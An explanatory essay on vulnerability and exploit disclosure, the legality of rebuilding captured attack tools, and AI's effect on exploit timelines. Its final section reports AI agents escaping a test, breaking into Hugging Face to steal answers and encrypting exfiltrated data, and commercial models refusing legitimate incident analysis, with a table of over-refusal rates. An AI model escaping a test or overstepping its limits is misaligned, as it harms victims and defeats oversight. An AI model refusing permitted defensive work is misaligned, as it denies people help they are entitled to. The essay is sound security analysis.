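An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software should prevent, such as running a stranger's commands on a server. Security researchers write exploits to prove that flaws are real, and they have argued for decades about whether to publish them. Supporters of full disclosure wanted every detail made public immediately, so users could protect themselves and software companies could not ignore the problem. Opponents wanted researchers to tell only the company, or nobody, because attackers also read public announcements.

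Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, and its deadline gave companies a reason to hurry. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team angered Apple and Microsoft by publishing flaws in their products after the companies missed the deadline. Google then added a 14-day grace period for companies that had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. In 2021 Project Zero also began holding back technical details for 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* set a deadline of seven days instead of 90 for flaws that attackers were already using.

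These rules did not settle whether researchers should publish a working exploit while many users still lack the patch. That question came up in March 2021, when GitHub removed a researcher's code.

### The removal of the Exchange exploit

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four previously unknown flaws to break into Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. The company issued emergency patches, and more hacking groups joined the attacks. A week later, about 125,000 servers still lacked the patches, according to an estimate in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021).

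On March 10 Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours. A spokesperson told the news site Vice that GitHub had received reports of code for "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited".

Jang did not object to the removal. He told Vice that he had wanted to give people a last chance to patch their servers, and that the code would help researchers studying the flaws. He had also left errors in it, "just for trolling the reader", as Malwarebytes (2021) quoted him. Three researchers told another news site that the code worked after some adjustments, so the errors were little protection.

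Other researchers were angrier than Jang. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security company TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed exploit code for its own product after releasing a patch. Some critics accused GitHub of a double standard. Marcus Hutchins, of the security company Kryptos Logic, replied that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too, and doubted that Microsoft had played any part in the removal. Microsoft declined to comment, so its role is hard to establish, but the scale of the attacks is enough to explain the decision.

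The more important disagreement was about whether researchers should publish an exploit once a patch is available. Publishing exploits for patched flaws was standard practice, and Metasploit, a free testing tool that criminals also use, included many of them. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero regretted that researchers could not share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Hutchins pointed out that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched, and said that releasing a complete exploit in those circumstances was "not security research".

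Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that exploit code can give organisations an incentive to install a patch. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports that other analysts answered that some small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly. Moussouris's argument is reasonable in general but weak in this case. By March 10 attackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, and all 56 FBI field offices were investigating. An administrator who still hadn't patched despite that news was unlikely to do so because of exploit code on GitHub.

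A better argument for publishing the code was that it could help defenders detect attacks. The security company Tenable, in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, complained that the removal had kept defenders from analysing the exploit while attackers carried on. But copies remained on archive sites, where determined defenders and attackers could still find them. The removal probably delayed only people who would not look very hard, including some criminals who did not yet have an exploit of their own.

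That small delay still mattered, because administrators were installing patches every day. Jang could have waited a few weeks and kept most of the research value. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary suggested studying the exploit privately and publishing advice on defending against it. Even that would not have satisfied everyone. According to Gridinsoft, the security company Praetorian had been severely criticized for describing the flaws in detail, although it had not published its exploit.

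### GitHub's policy on dual-use code

GitHub then tried to write clearer rules. In April 2021, its security chief proposed to ban "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code in support of security research" (Hanley, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, 2021). When GitHub adopted a revised version on June 4, Hanley accepted that some of the draft had been broad enough to sound hostile to dual-use projects. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits such projects and says it assumes that their authors mean well.

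Under the policy, users may not use GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware from it. GitHub may also restrict dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site to distribute it. It normally requires visitors to log in to see the code, removes code completely only as a last resort, and lets authors appeal. It recommends but does not require that authors describe any dangerous content in a disclaimer and give a contact address.

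GitHub would have had a weaker case against Jang under these rules, because in March it had objected that attackers were exploiting the flaws, not that they were fetching his code from its site. However, Jang had posted his code as a gist, a simple format for sharing pieces of code, and the policy does mention complete removal for gists because GitHub can't put a login in front of them.

The policy also appears to let researchers post rebuilt attack tools, since it covers research into malware as well as exploits. GitHub will probably host the code unless attackers are already abusing it on a large scale, so a team that has rebuilt a tool can't leave the decision about whether to publish it to GitHub.

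### RiskSense's rebuild of EternalBlue

Researchers at the security company RiskSense had rebuilt a captured attack tool by hand four years before the Exchange dispute. The tool, EternalBlue, was an exploit for Windows, allegedly written by the US National Security Agency. An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it on April 14, 2017, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw. On May 12 a ransomware program called WannaCry used it to spread around the world.

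Two days later, the RiskSense team finished its version for Metasploit, and some news reports wrongly claimed that WannaCry had copied it. Dillon and Davis (2017), in *ETERNALBLUE Exploit Analysis and Port to Microsoft Windows 10*, wrote that WannaCry's makers had instead used a recording of the original exploit's network traffic, made for research. The RiskSense researchers had an interest in clearing their code, but the dates support them. If they are right about the recording, the attackers used a by-product of someone's analysis and did not need anyone to publish a rebuilt exploit.

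The team's version left out everything the exploit did not need. It got past detection rules that government agencies and antivirus companies had recommended, which showed that those rules matched one copy of the tool and could miss another. Analysis alone would have been less convincing. But Metasploit is public, so attackers also got a version that the recommended rules missed. A team that finds such a gap today could tell whoever wrote the rules before it releases anything.

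The researchers then made the exploit work on a version of Windows 10 that the leaked tool could not attack. This time they published a paper but not the source code, citing the sensitive nature of the exploit and "other time constraints". They said the code would not be available until later. They also left out some details of the process that they thought only attackers could use, and had no immediate plans to publish code for exploits that went beyond the original ones.

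The researchers had thus released code for what was already public and withheld what was new. That was sensible, since attackers already had the leaked tool, while an exploit for Windows 10 would have given them more targets. It is less clear how much the omissions protected anyone, because the paper was still a long technical account. Lack of time was also one of the stated reasons for withholding the code.

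In September 2017, Check Point published a fuller analysis, *EternalBlue* (Grossman, 2017), because several details were still unknown and nobody had explained the exploit from end to end. These may not have been the details that RiskSense withheld. But Grossman hoped the analysis would improve people's understanding, so at least one other company thought researchers could use more detail than was available.

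RiskSense's most useful release may have been a free scanner that showed administrators which of their machines lacked the patch. RiskSense published it on March 29, before the leak, and it became very popular after WannaCry.

### Whether published exploits lead to more attacks

The largest study of the question is the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), which the security company Kenna commissioned. It covers almost 60,000 flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020, and combines records of published exploit code, attacks that security devices detected, and patching at nearly 500 organisations.

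Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. So attackers used 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 out of 6.5) but only 2.6% of the others (2.4 out of 93.5). Among the flaws they used, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. But about two thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code.

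These differences are large, but they don't show that the code caused the attacks. Researchers and attackers are both drawn to flaws that affect popular software, are easy to exploit and give a lot of control. Those flaws would attract more code and more attacks even if no attacker ever read a researcher's work. In some cases the attacks may have come first and prompted a researcher to write the code. Public code also makes attacks easier to recognise, so the devices may have missed more attacks on flaws without public code.

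Cyentia looked at timing to get closer to the cause. Attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. Detection signatures took longer to appear when the code came out first, so Cyentia rejected the possibility that early code had only helped defenders notice attacks sooner. It concluded that early code helps attackers and said it had ruled out every other explanation.

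Late patches could explain some of the 98-day shift, and Cyentia had not ruled this out. It counted the days from the patch's release. When a patch is late, exploit code is more likely to come out before it, and other events also look early by comparison, so some of the shift would appear even if the code had no effect. The figure also doesn't apply to Jang's code, which came out after the patch.

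Cyentia's first *Prioritization to Prediction* report, from 2018, found that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. This evidence is better in one respect, because it covers the time around the release. But half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's announcement, which also attracts attackers, so the announcement may explain some of the rise.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham compared full and limited disclosure of security flaws. They found that attacks came earlier and reached more of the possible targets after full disclosure, but the total number of attacks was the same. Earlier attacks probably do more damage, because fewer people have installed the patch by then.

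Faulty records can make the link between published exploit code and attacks look stronger than it is. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a database in which 2,225 of 5,620 supposed signs of attack were really entries for published exploit code. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure from 458 to 86. A study based on the uncorrected data would have found that exploit code and attacks often occur together, partly because it would have counted the same entries as both.

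Published code probably does bring some attacks forward, but nobody has a good estimate of how many or by how much. There is less evidence about its effect on patching. In Cyentia's data, organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did, so early publication did not seem to speed up fixes. But Moussouris was talking about code published after a patch, and this comparison does not test whether such code persuades people to install the patch.

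Defenders can also use published exploits to detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns public exploits into rules for finding attacks in computer logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws tested, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. Defenders who used the code promptly could have had a rule about three weeks sooner, although attackers could also have used the code during that time.

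### What faster exploits change

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a company patched a previously undisclosed flaw, then gradually declined. Working out an exploit from a patch used to take skill and time, which gave users a chance to update first.

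AI models have removed much of that delay. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote for Project Zero that assuming no delay between patch and exploit is now "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that the median gap between a flaw's publication and its first exploit on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. Part of that drop may not be real, because the 2025 figure could be missing exploits that take a year or more to appear.

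Models also make it more likely that an attacker will find a flaw while its discoverer is keeping it secret. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing that it had reported a flaw within about a week of telling the company. Willis (2025) said the announcements would name the product and give the dates, but no technical details. That is less information than the developer had, but it may become enough to find the flaw as models improve.

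Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for publishing flaws in November 2026. Project Zero will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the software company has fixed them, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It is making the change gradually because companies warned that a sudden one would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic keeps its seven-day limit for flaws under attack and makes exceptions for software that is hard to update.

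Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about the period after a patch. Project Zero has dropped its extra 30-day delay, which Silvanovich thinks now gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before it shares full technical details. Project Zero is probably right about attackers who have good models and know how to use them. Waiting may still slow down other attackers, and it does defenders little harm if the first announcement contains enough to detect an attack.

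Some early evidence suggests that finding and publishing more flaws need not lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, and the number exploited did not change.

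The model had apparently found flaws that attackers did not know about, and publishing them did not lead to a wave of attacks. But Mosk could track the flaws only until late October 2026, and attacks on Chinese products usually become known much later, which makes the comparison less reliable. The result is also about disclosing flaws, not releasing exploits. Mosk describes public exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked".

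If a model can write an exploit from a patch within hours, the arguments on both sides of the 2021 dispute are weaker. Taking down one copy would protect few servers, and defenders who need an exploit for testing could have a model write one. Publication would mainly help attackers who lack a capable model or the skill to check its output.

### Why a rebuilt tool is a different problem

Coordinated disclosure works because a patch ends the danger, but no patch would stop a tool like VoidLink. It runs on a machine that an attacker has already compromised, where it uses ordinary operating system features to receive commands, hide itself and steal passwords.

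Some captured tools contain an exploit for an unpatched flaw. The researcher should report that part to the software's maker immediately under the normal rules, and treat the rest of the tool separately. The analogy with published flaws works well for RiskSense because EternalBlue was nearly all exploit. Anyone who installed Microsoft's patch was safe from both the original and the rebuilt versions.

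The danger from a rebuilt tool declines slowly, as detection improves and attackers move on to other methods. A responsible researcher therefore has several parties to inform, none of which can end the danger alone.

Researchers should notify victims first, without waiting for a rebuild to be finished or even started. Captured files may contain victims' addresses or stolen passwords, and anyone who has those files has a duty to tell the people affected, even if no one rebuilds the tool.

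**Detection vendors**, the companies that make security products, can do the most to protect everyone else. They need the captured samples and a description of what the tool does. A rebuilt version is useful to them if it behaves in ways that their detection rules miss, as RiskSense's did. Antivirus companies already exchange malware under controlled conditions, and rebuilt samples can be exchanged the same way if they are labeled as rebuilt. Independent researchers may not have access to these exchanges and would need a company they trust to pass the material on.

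If the captured material includes an attacker's prompts, the model provider may be able to find the account that sent them, close it and look for related accounts. This is probably more useful than learning about the rebuild, and it requires sharing only material the attacker wrote. The provider can also learn that its safeguards failed to stop a rebuild.

Anthropic has a reporting channel that partly fits. In 2026 it launched a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security problems, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. It also gave an email address for comments on its safeguards. Anthropic intends the model's classifiers to block all malware development but let people take malware apart for analysis. If Fable 5 rebuilt a backdoor for an ordinary user, the safeguards would have failed, and Anthropic would presumably want to hear about it even if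 the user had asked in plain words. If it did so for a researcher with special permission, the model would have worked as intended and there would be nothing to report.

Reporting a jailbreak privately also keeps its score lower on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability. But a provider can fix only its own models, and a report to the developer of an open-weight model would help only with future versions.

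National response teams, which coordinate the handling of cyberattacks within a country, can reach victims who would ignore an email from a stranger, and can contact their counterparts when the victims are in several countries. Researchers could turn to such a team if a provider or security company does not answer. Under its own disclosure policy, Anthropic similarly aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the people responsible for a program have not replied after 15 days.

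### What a deadline would be for

For a rebuilt tool, a deadline would mainly determine when the researchers publish their findings. It would give detection vendors time to prepare rules, and it would stop a model provider from delaying an embarrassing result indefinitely. Thirty days seems enough for both. Anthropic will soon expect companies to fix serious flaws in that time, and writing a detection rule is usually easier than fixing a product.

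If attackers are already using the tool, defenders cannot wait 30 days for a way to recognise it. In 2021 GitHub gave active attacks as a reason to remove code, while Project Zero treats them as a reason to publish within seven days instead of 90. Both can be right, because defenders urgently need a warning and a way to detect the attack, but most of them can do without a working exploit. A team with a captured tool could likewise publish the signs of an infection within days and keep the rebuilt code private.

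The code or the recipe should not be released just because the deadline has passed. Project Zero can publish on a fixed date because users should by then have a patch or some other protection, and because a company that knows the date has a reason to provide one. A recipe for VoidLink, however, would be about as dangerous on day 31 as on day 30. It would be better to release it only once some condition is met, for example that attackers can already get an equally good tool elsewhere.

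Project Zero is moving away from conditions because they require judgement. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich wrote that negotiating with companies over whether each one was fixed was becoming unmanageable. Security companies have published far fewer rebuilds, so they can still decide case by case. If AI makes rebuilding routine, they may need a simpler rule, and the safest one would be never to release the instructions.

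### What researchers leave out

According to Malwarebytes, most researchers deliberately omit parts of a proof of concept. How well this works depends on which parts they omit. Jang left in errors that other researchers could fix, and an AI coding tool could probably fix many such errors today. RiskSense withheld an entire exploit that nobody else had published, which was much harder to replace. Praetorian also withheld its exploit, but its critics thought the description it published would be enough to help attackers.

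Researchers should therefore leave out what would take an attacker longest to work out, and assume that a model can supply the rest. For a regenerated tool, the parts to leave out are usually the captured plans and the prompts. A team could check a redacted draft by giving it to a model in isolation, much as Flores and colleagues suggested for threat reports.

A team can safely publish a record of whom it told and when, because the record gives attackers almost no useful information. Reports on software flaws often include such a timeline. For a rebuilt tool, it would show whether victims had been warned and whether the model's provider had a chance to respond, which Check Point's account of VoidLink left unclear.

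## German law on hacking tools and the exceptions for research

A researcher who wants to rebuild a captured tool also has to check whether making it is legal. Most computer-crime offences concern what people do to other people's machines, but Section 202c of the German Criminal Code can make it a crime to produce a program even if nobody has used it yet.

The section took effect on August 11, 2007. Its original text appears in BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. It applies to anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an act". Other sections extend it to altering data and sabotaging computers, so it can cover ransomware as well as spying tools. The maximum penalty was originally one year in prison.

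The government wanted to act before an attack took place. Hacking tools were easy to use and people could download them almost anonymously, so the government argued that the law had to punish their distribution.

### Why researchers objected

People who test a company's defences use many of the same programs as intruders. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked the government to check whether its draft protected well-meaning users. The government replied that the draft did protect them and kept the wording.

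Two organisations later told the Constitutional Court that the section was based on a misunderstanding of software. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued that a program's purpose depends on how someone uses it. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), a professional body for computer scientists, agreed and added that testers and university teachers needed malware for their work. The Club also doubted that the law would hinder criminals, who could get their tools from abroad.

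The argument about purpose works well for a network scanner, which administrators and attackers use in the same way, but less well for a spying tool like VoidLink. Even VoidLink could be used in an authorised test, though, so a program's design alone can't show that the person who has it is preparing a crime.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

The managing director of a security company, a computer science professor in Berlin and a Linux user had asked the court to review the section. In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because the section did not cover the activities they had described.

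The court set separate tests for the program and the person. The section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for one of the listed crimes. That intention must be visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. Even being especially suitable for crime is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the section. The court held that including them would stretch a criminal law beyond its wording, which the German constitution forbids.

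The person must also be preparing a crime, their own or someone else's. Conditional intent is enough, meaning that they expect someone to use the program illegally and accept this for the sake of another goal, even if they do not want the crime to happen. Courts need concrete evidence of this intent, because a person who carelessly trusts that nothing will go wrong does not have it.

The professor had given his students scanning tools through his website, where anyone could download them, and he knew that a few students had misused them. The court did not have to decide whether he had accepted the misuse, because the tools were dual-use. The managing director's case was harder because his company also used malware that came from anonymous hacker forums and was probably written for crime. But he was not preparing a crime, because his clients had agreed to the tests. The court suggested that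 he could reduce any remaining legal risk by documenting his procedures and his clients' consent.

The decision is less clear about writing malware. The court's conclusion about the managing director covers obtaining malicious programs and passing them on inside the company. The court also quoted the government's statement, made in defence of its draft, that people may produce programs for security tests, for developing security software or for training. That statement is not a ruling, though a German judge would probably give it a lot of weight.

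### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

The treaty behind section 202c gives better support for the same conclusion. Germany and other countries signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in 2001, and its Article 6 requires them to punish the misuse of hacking tools. When the German parliament passed section 202c, its legal affairs committee said that courts should interpret a program's purpose in line with that article.

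According to the Council of Europe's official explanatory report, the drafters compromised by covering tools objectively designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence. They had considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that. They also rejected covering every tool, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone.

Article 6 then excludes making, obtaining or distributing a tool for any purpose other than committing one of the listed crimes. It gives authorised testing and the protection of computer systems as examples. Because these are only examples, the exclusion should also cover research like Check Point's experiment, which did not test anyone's defences.

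The treaty is more lenient than German law about intent. Under its explanatory report, the offence requires a direct intent that the tool be used for crime, whereas the German court treated conditional intent as enough. Countries may be stricter than the treaty requires. A researcher who publishes a tool and reluctantly accepts that criminals will use it could therefore be guilty in Germany for something the treaty doesn't oblige countries to punish.

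### Rebuilding malware in a closed laboratory

Suppose a researcher in Germany gives an attacker's captured plans to a model, gets a working spying tool, and runs it only on the laboratory's own machines. It is unclear whether the copy is a program made for crime. The researcher developed it to study it, but a prosecutor could argue that its purpose came from the attacker's plans and still shows in its design. The 2009 decision does not settle this, because nobody in that case had rebuilt a criminal's program.

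The researcher is very probably safe either way, because no crime is expected. An accidental escape would not change this if the researcher had taken precautions and honestly trusted them. If the researcher had foreseen an escape and accepted it, conditional intent would be a real possibility. A record of the experiment's purpose, its containment and who had access would help to show which case applies.

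A laboratory that uses only its own machines also doesn't need other people's permission, which testers often cannot get. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper for the GI, describe an independent researcher who asked product managers for permission to analyse their products. Only 15% replied, and about 13% of those asked allowed an analysis without restrictive conditions.

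How the researcher got the captured material may be a bigger legal problem than the rebuild. Section 202a punishes anyone who, without authority, overcomes a security measure to gain access to data not meant for them. Check Point's files came from a directory that the developer had left open, so there was apparently nothing to overcome. A researcher who got past the password on an attacker's server would be in a much worse position, because the section makes no exception for criminals' servers. Petersen and colleagues point out that gaining the ability to read the data is enough for an offence, even if the researcher never looks at it.

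Copyright law matters when researchers start from a finished program, as Intezer did with the Turla backdoor. Petersen and colleagues explain that German law lets people turn a program back into source code without the owner's permission only when they need to make other software work with it. Petersen and colleagues want an exception for finding and reporting flaws. A spy agency is unlikely to sue over its backdoor, so the rule is a bigger problem for researchers who study commercial software.

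### Publishing the rebuilt tool

The legal risk rises sharply when a researcher shares the tool. The Constitutional Court warned that even someone with a lawful purpose can commit the offence by giving a criminal program to people they have no reason to trust. Posting it freely online suggests conditional intent, because the person cannot keep track of who gets it. Sending a labelled copy to an antivirus company through an established exchange is much safer, since the sender has good reason to expect a lawful use.

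A researcher who posts a rebuilt tool openly would therefore have to rely mainly on the argument that the tool was not made for crime. MITRE could argue this fairly well for its library, because it writes its software for testing and publishes it with plans for running the tests. The argument would be harder to make for a near-exact copy of a group's private backdoor. The researcher could strengthen it by building the copy to work only on a test network, so that the design shows its purpose. GitHub's willingness to host dual-use code would not be a defence, because a website's rules do not change the criminal law.

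Hidden Tear shows why a disclaimer might not protect a researcher. If German law had applied to Utku Sen, his warning against criminal use would have been evidence of a lawful purpose. But he also said the code was a trap for unskilled criminals, which could work only if they used it. A prosecutor could have argued that he expected crimes and accepted them for the sake of his goal. Sen could have replied that he developed the program to teach people and to undermine ransomware, so it did not meet the court's test for a criminal program. That defense might have succeeded, but few researchers would want to rely on it.

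Section 202c covers programs, passwords and access codes. A reproduction recipe written as a plain-language specification is none of these, even if a model can turn it into malware within a day, so publishing one probably falls outside the section. A person who gives a recipe to a particular criminal might still be guilty of helping with a crime. When parliament passed the section in 2007, this gap mattered less because turning a specification into a program took a skilled programmer. Closing the gap would be difficult, because a law against detailed descriptions of malware would also put ordinary threat reports at risk.

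### The American policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer only to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Finding flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify.

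This definition covers access to computers and does not mention making malware. The omission is mostly harmless for a rebuild in a closed laboratory, because the Act is mainly about unauthorised access and damage, and the researcher is working on the laboratory's own machines. The policy also does not clearly protect someone who enters an attacker's server to copy its files, since that person is collecting evidence and not necessarily testing or fixing a flaw. It does not protect a researcher who publishes a working tool if prosecutors charge that researcher with helping someone else's attack.

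Even for research it covers, the policy instructs prosecutors but does not change the law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) notes that prosecutors should consider both what the person did and what they intended. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy does not affect civil claims, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the government has decided not to charge.

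Section 202c applies at an earlier stage of the work than the American policy. A German researcher who builds a tool at home has to consider section 202c before touching anyone else's computer, while the American policy becomes relevant only when the researcher gains access to one. The policy doesn't give American researchers permission to make malware, and it doesn't apply in German courts.

### Reforms and safe harbours

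German reformers have concentrated on access too. BMJ (2024), a draft law from the Federal Ministry of Justice, was meant to clearly separate legitimate security research from crime. Kipker pointed out in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft would have changed the sections on spying, interception and altering data but left section 202c alone. The draft could still have helped people who make tools, because making a tool for lawful access is not preparing a crime. It would have done little for someone who publishes a rebuilt backdoor, because the problem there is what strangers might do with it.

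The government that wrote the draft did not take it any further. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research, but *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 this was still only a vague declaration of intent. Rudl also recalls the case of Lilith Wittmann, a researcher who found a serious flaw in a political party's app and gave the party time to fix it before going public. She still faced a criminal complaint, though the case ended well for her.

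Petersen and colleagues would go much further than the ministry. They propose changing or abolishing section 202c so that the law would punish people for using hacking tools illegally, but not for making or distributing them. They also write that researchers cannot learn to use such tools without breaking the law, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the 2009 decision. Their stronger argument is that the law deters researchers, because even one who would eventually win in court may have to pay a lawyer and may lose their computers to a police search in the meantime.

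Abolishing the section would also protect people who knowingly release complete malware to anyone who wants it. A narrower reform could write the court's two tests and the Article 6 exclusion into the section. That would reassure people who build tools for research and still allow punishment for reckless publication.

Other European countries protect some researchers by law. According to Petersen and colleagues, seven explicitly allow ethical hacking, and two more do not prosecute it in certain circumstances. Portugal added an exemption in December 2025 for people who act in good faith and without a financial motive, cause no damage and promptly report what they find. Belgium requires researchers to report promptly to its national cybersecurity centre, intend no harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate. These conditions suit someone who has found a flaw in a product, but they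 fit poorly when someone has rebuilt a tool, because there may be no flaw to report.

Poland's exemption is more useful here. It protects people who act solely to secure computer systems, and because it is part of Poland's article on hacking tools, it appears to cover making a tool as well as using one. Publishing a tool would be harder to justify under the exemption, because a researcher would have to show that they released it to everyone solely to secure systems.

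Researchers who test AI models have asked developers for a private safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who follow agreed rules. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it can't stop a German prosecutor from applying section 202c or prevent a lawsuit from someone whose computers the rebuilt malware has damaged. It is also meant for research on the model itself. A researcher who asks a model for a backdoor to test its safeguards may qualify, but one who wants the backdoor to test antivirus products is an ordinary user, and the provider's terms of use may forbid the request even where criminal law allows it.

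## When a model refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a widely used site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws, and they were trying to steal its answers.

Hugging Face's security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse the break-in, and the models refused much of the work. Rebuilding an attacker's tool is controversial, but almost everyone would want a model to help a company investigate an intrusion into its own servers.

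### What Hugging Face reported

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the team first tried to analyze the attack logs with leading models that run on their providers' servers. This required sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

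A second report, on July 27, named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so they presumably did some of it. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes the engineers' complaint that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Anthropic says it wants Fable 5 to let people take malware apart for analysis, so at least some of these refusals look like mistakes by its own standard.

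The intruding agent had encrypted much of what it sent, and the team deciphered most of it with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) adds that the deciphering uncovered about four times as many stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys, as the first search of the logs. A company needs that list because anyone with a stolen key can get back in until the company replaces the key.

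Hugging Face said a second benefit of using its own machines was that no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company. That is true of the work done with GLM-5.2, but the other providers had already received the requests they blocked, which Hugging Face described as containing attack data.

### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face didn't say in its July 16 account how long the refusals held the team up. In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) wrote that switching models "delayed their response" but didn't say by how much.

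The agent's last action was on July 13, and by July 16 the team had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, nearly all of the roughly 17,600 it eventually recovered. If the team began the analysis after cutting off the agent, the refusals, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the first full analysis took about three days in total, which roughly limits how long the refusals could have delayed the work. Hugging Face said AI had let it do in hours what would usually take days, so switching models evidently did not cancel out the benefit of using AI.

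The refusals probably didn't give the agent more time inside Hugging Face's systems, either. The company's own AI system for sorting security alerts had first detected the break-in. The team was then already stopping the intrusion when it retrieved the logs it used to reconstruct the agent's actions.

A different failure did slow the response to the attack. According to ZenML, the alert system rated the intrusion as less serious than it was and did not call in the staff on duty. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also reports that several security tools produced signals that nobody connected in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which would probably have helped more than a model that agreed to assist the investigation.

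The case is therefore weaker evidence of harm than some commentary suggests, but it does show that a leading provider's safeguards can block an investigation at a bad moment. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared for that because it works with open-weight models every day. Another company might have lost much more time.

### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed study is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, from Scale AI. They analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the contest, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate. They looked at three models from 2024 and counted deflections and deliberately vague answers as refusals.

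| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| About making a system more secure ("hardening") | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| About responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
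| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Mentioning permission or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Not mentioning either | 11.6% |

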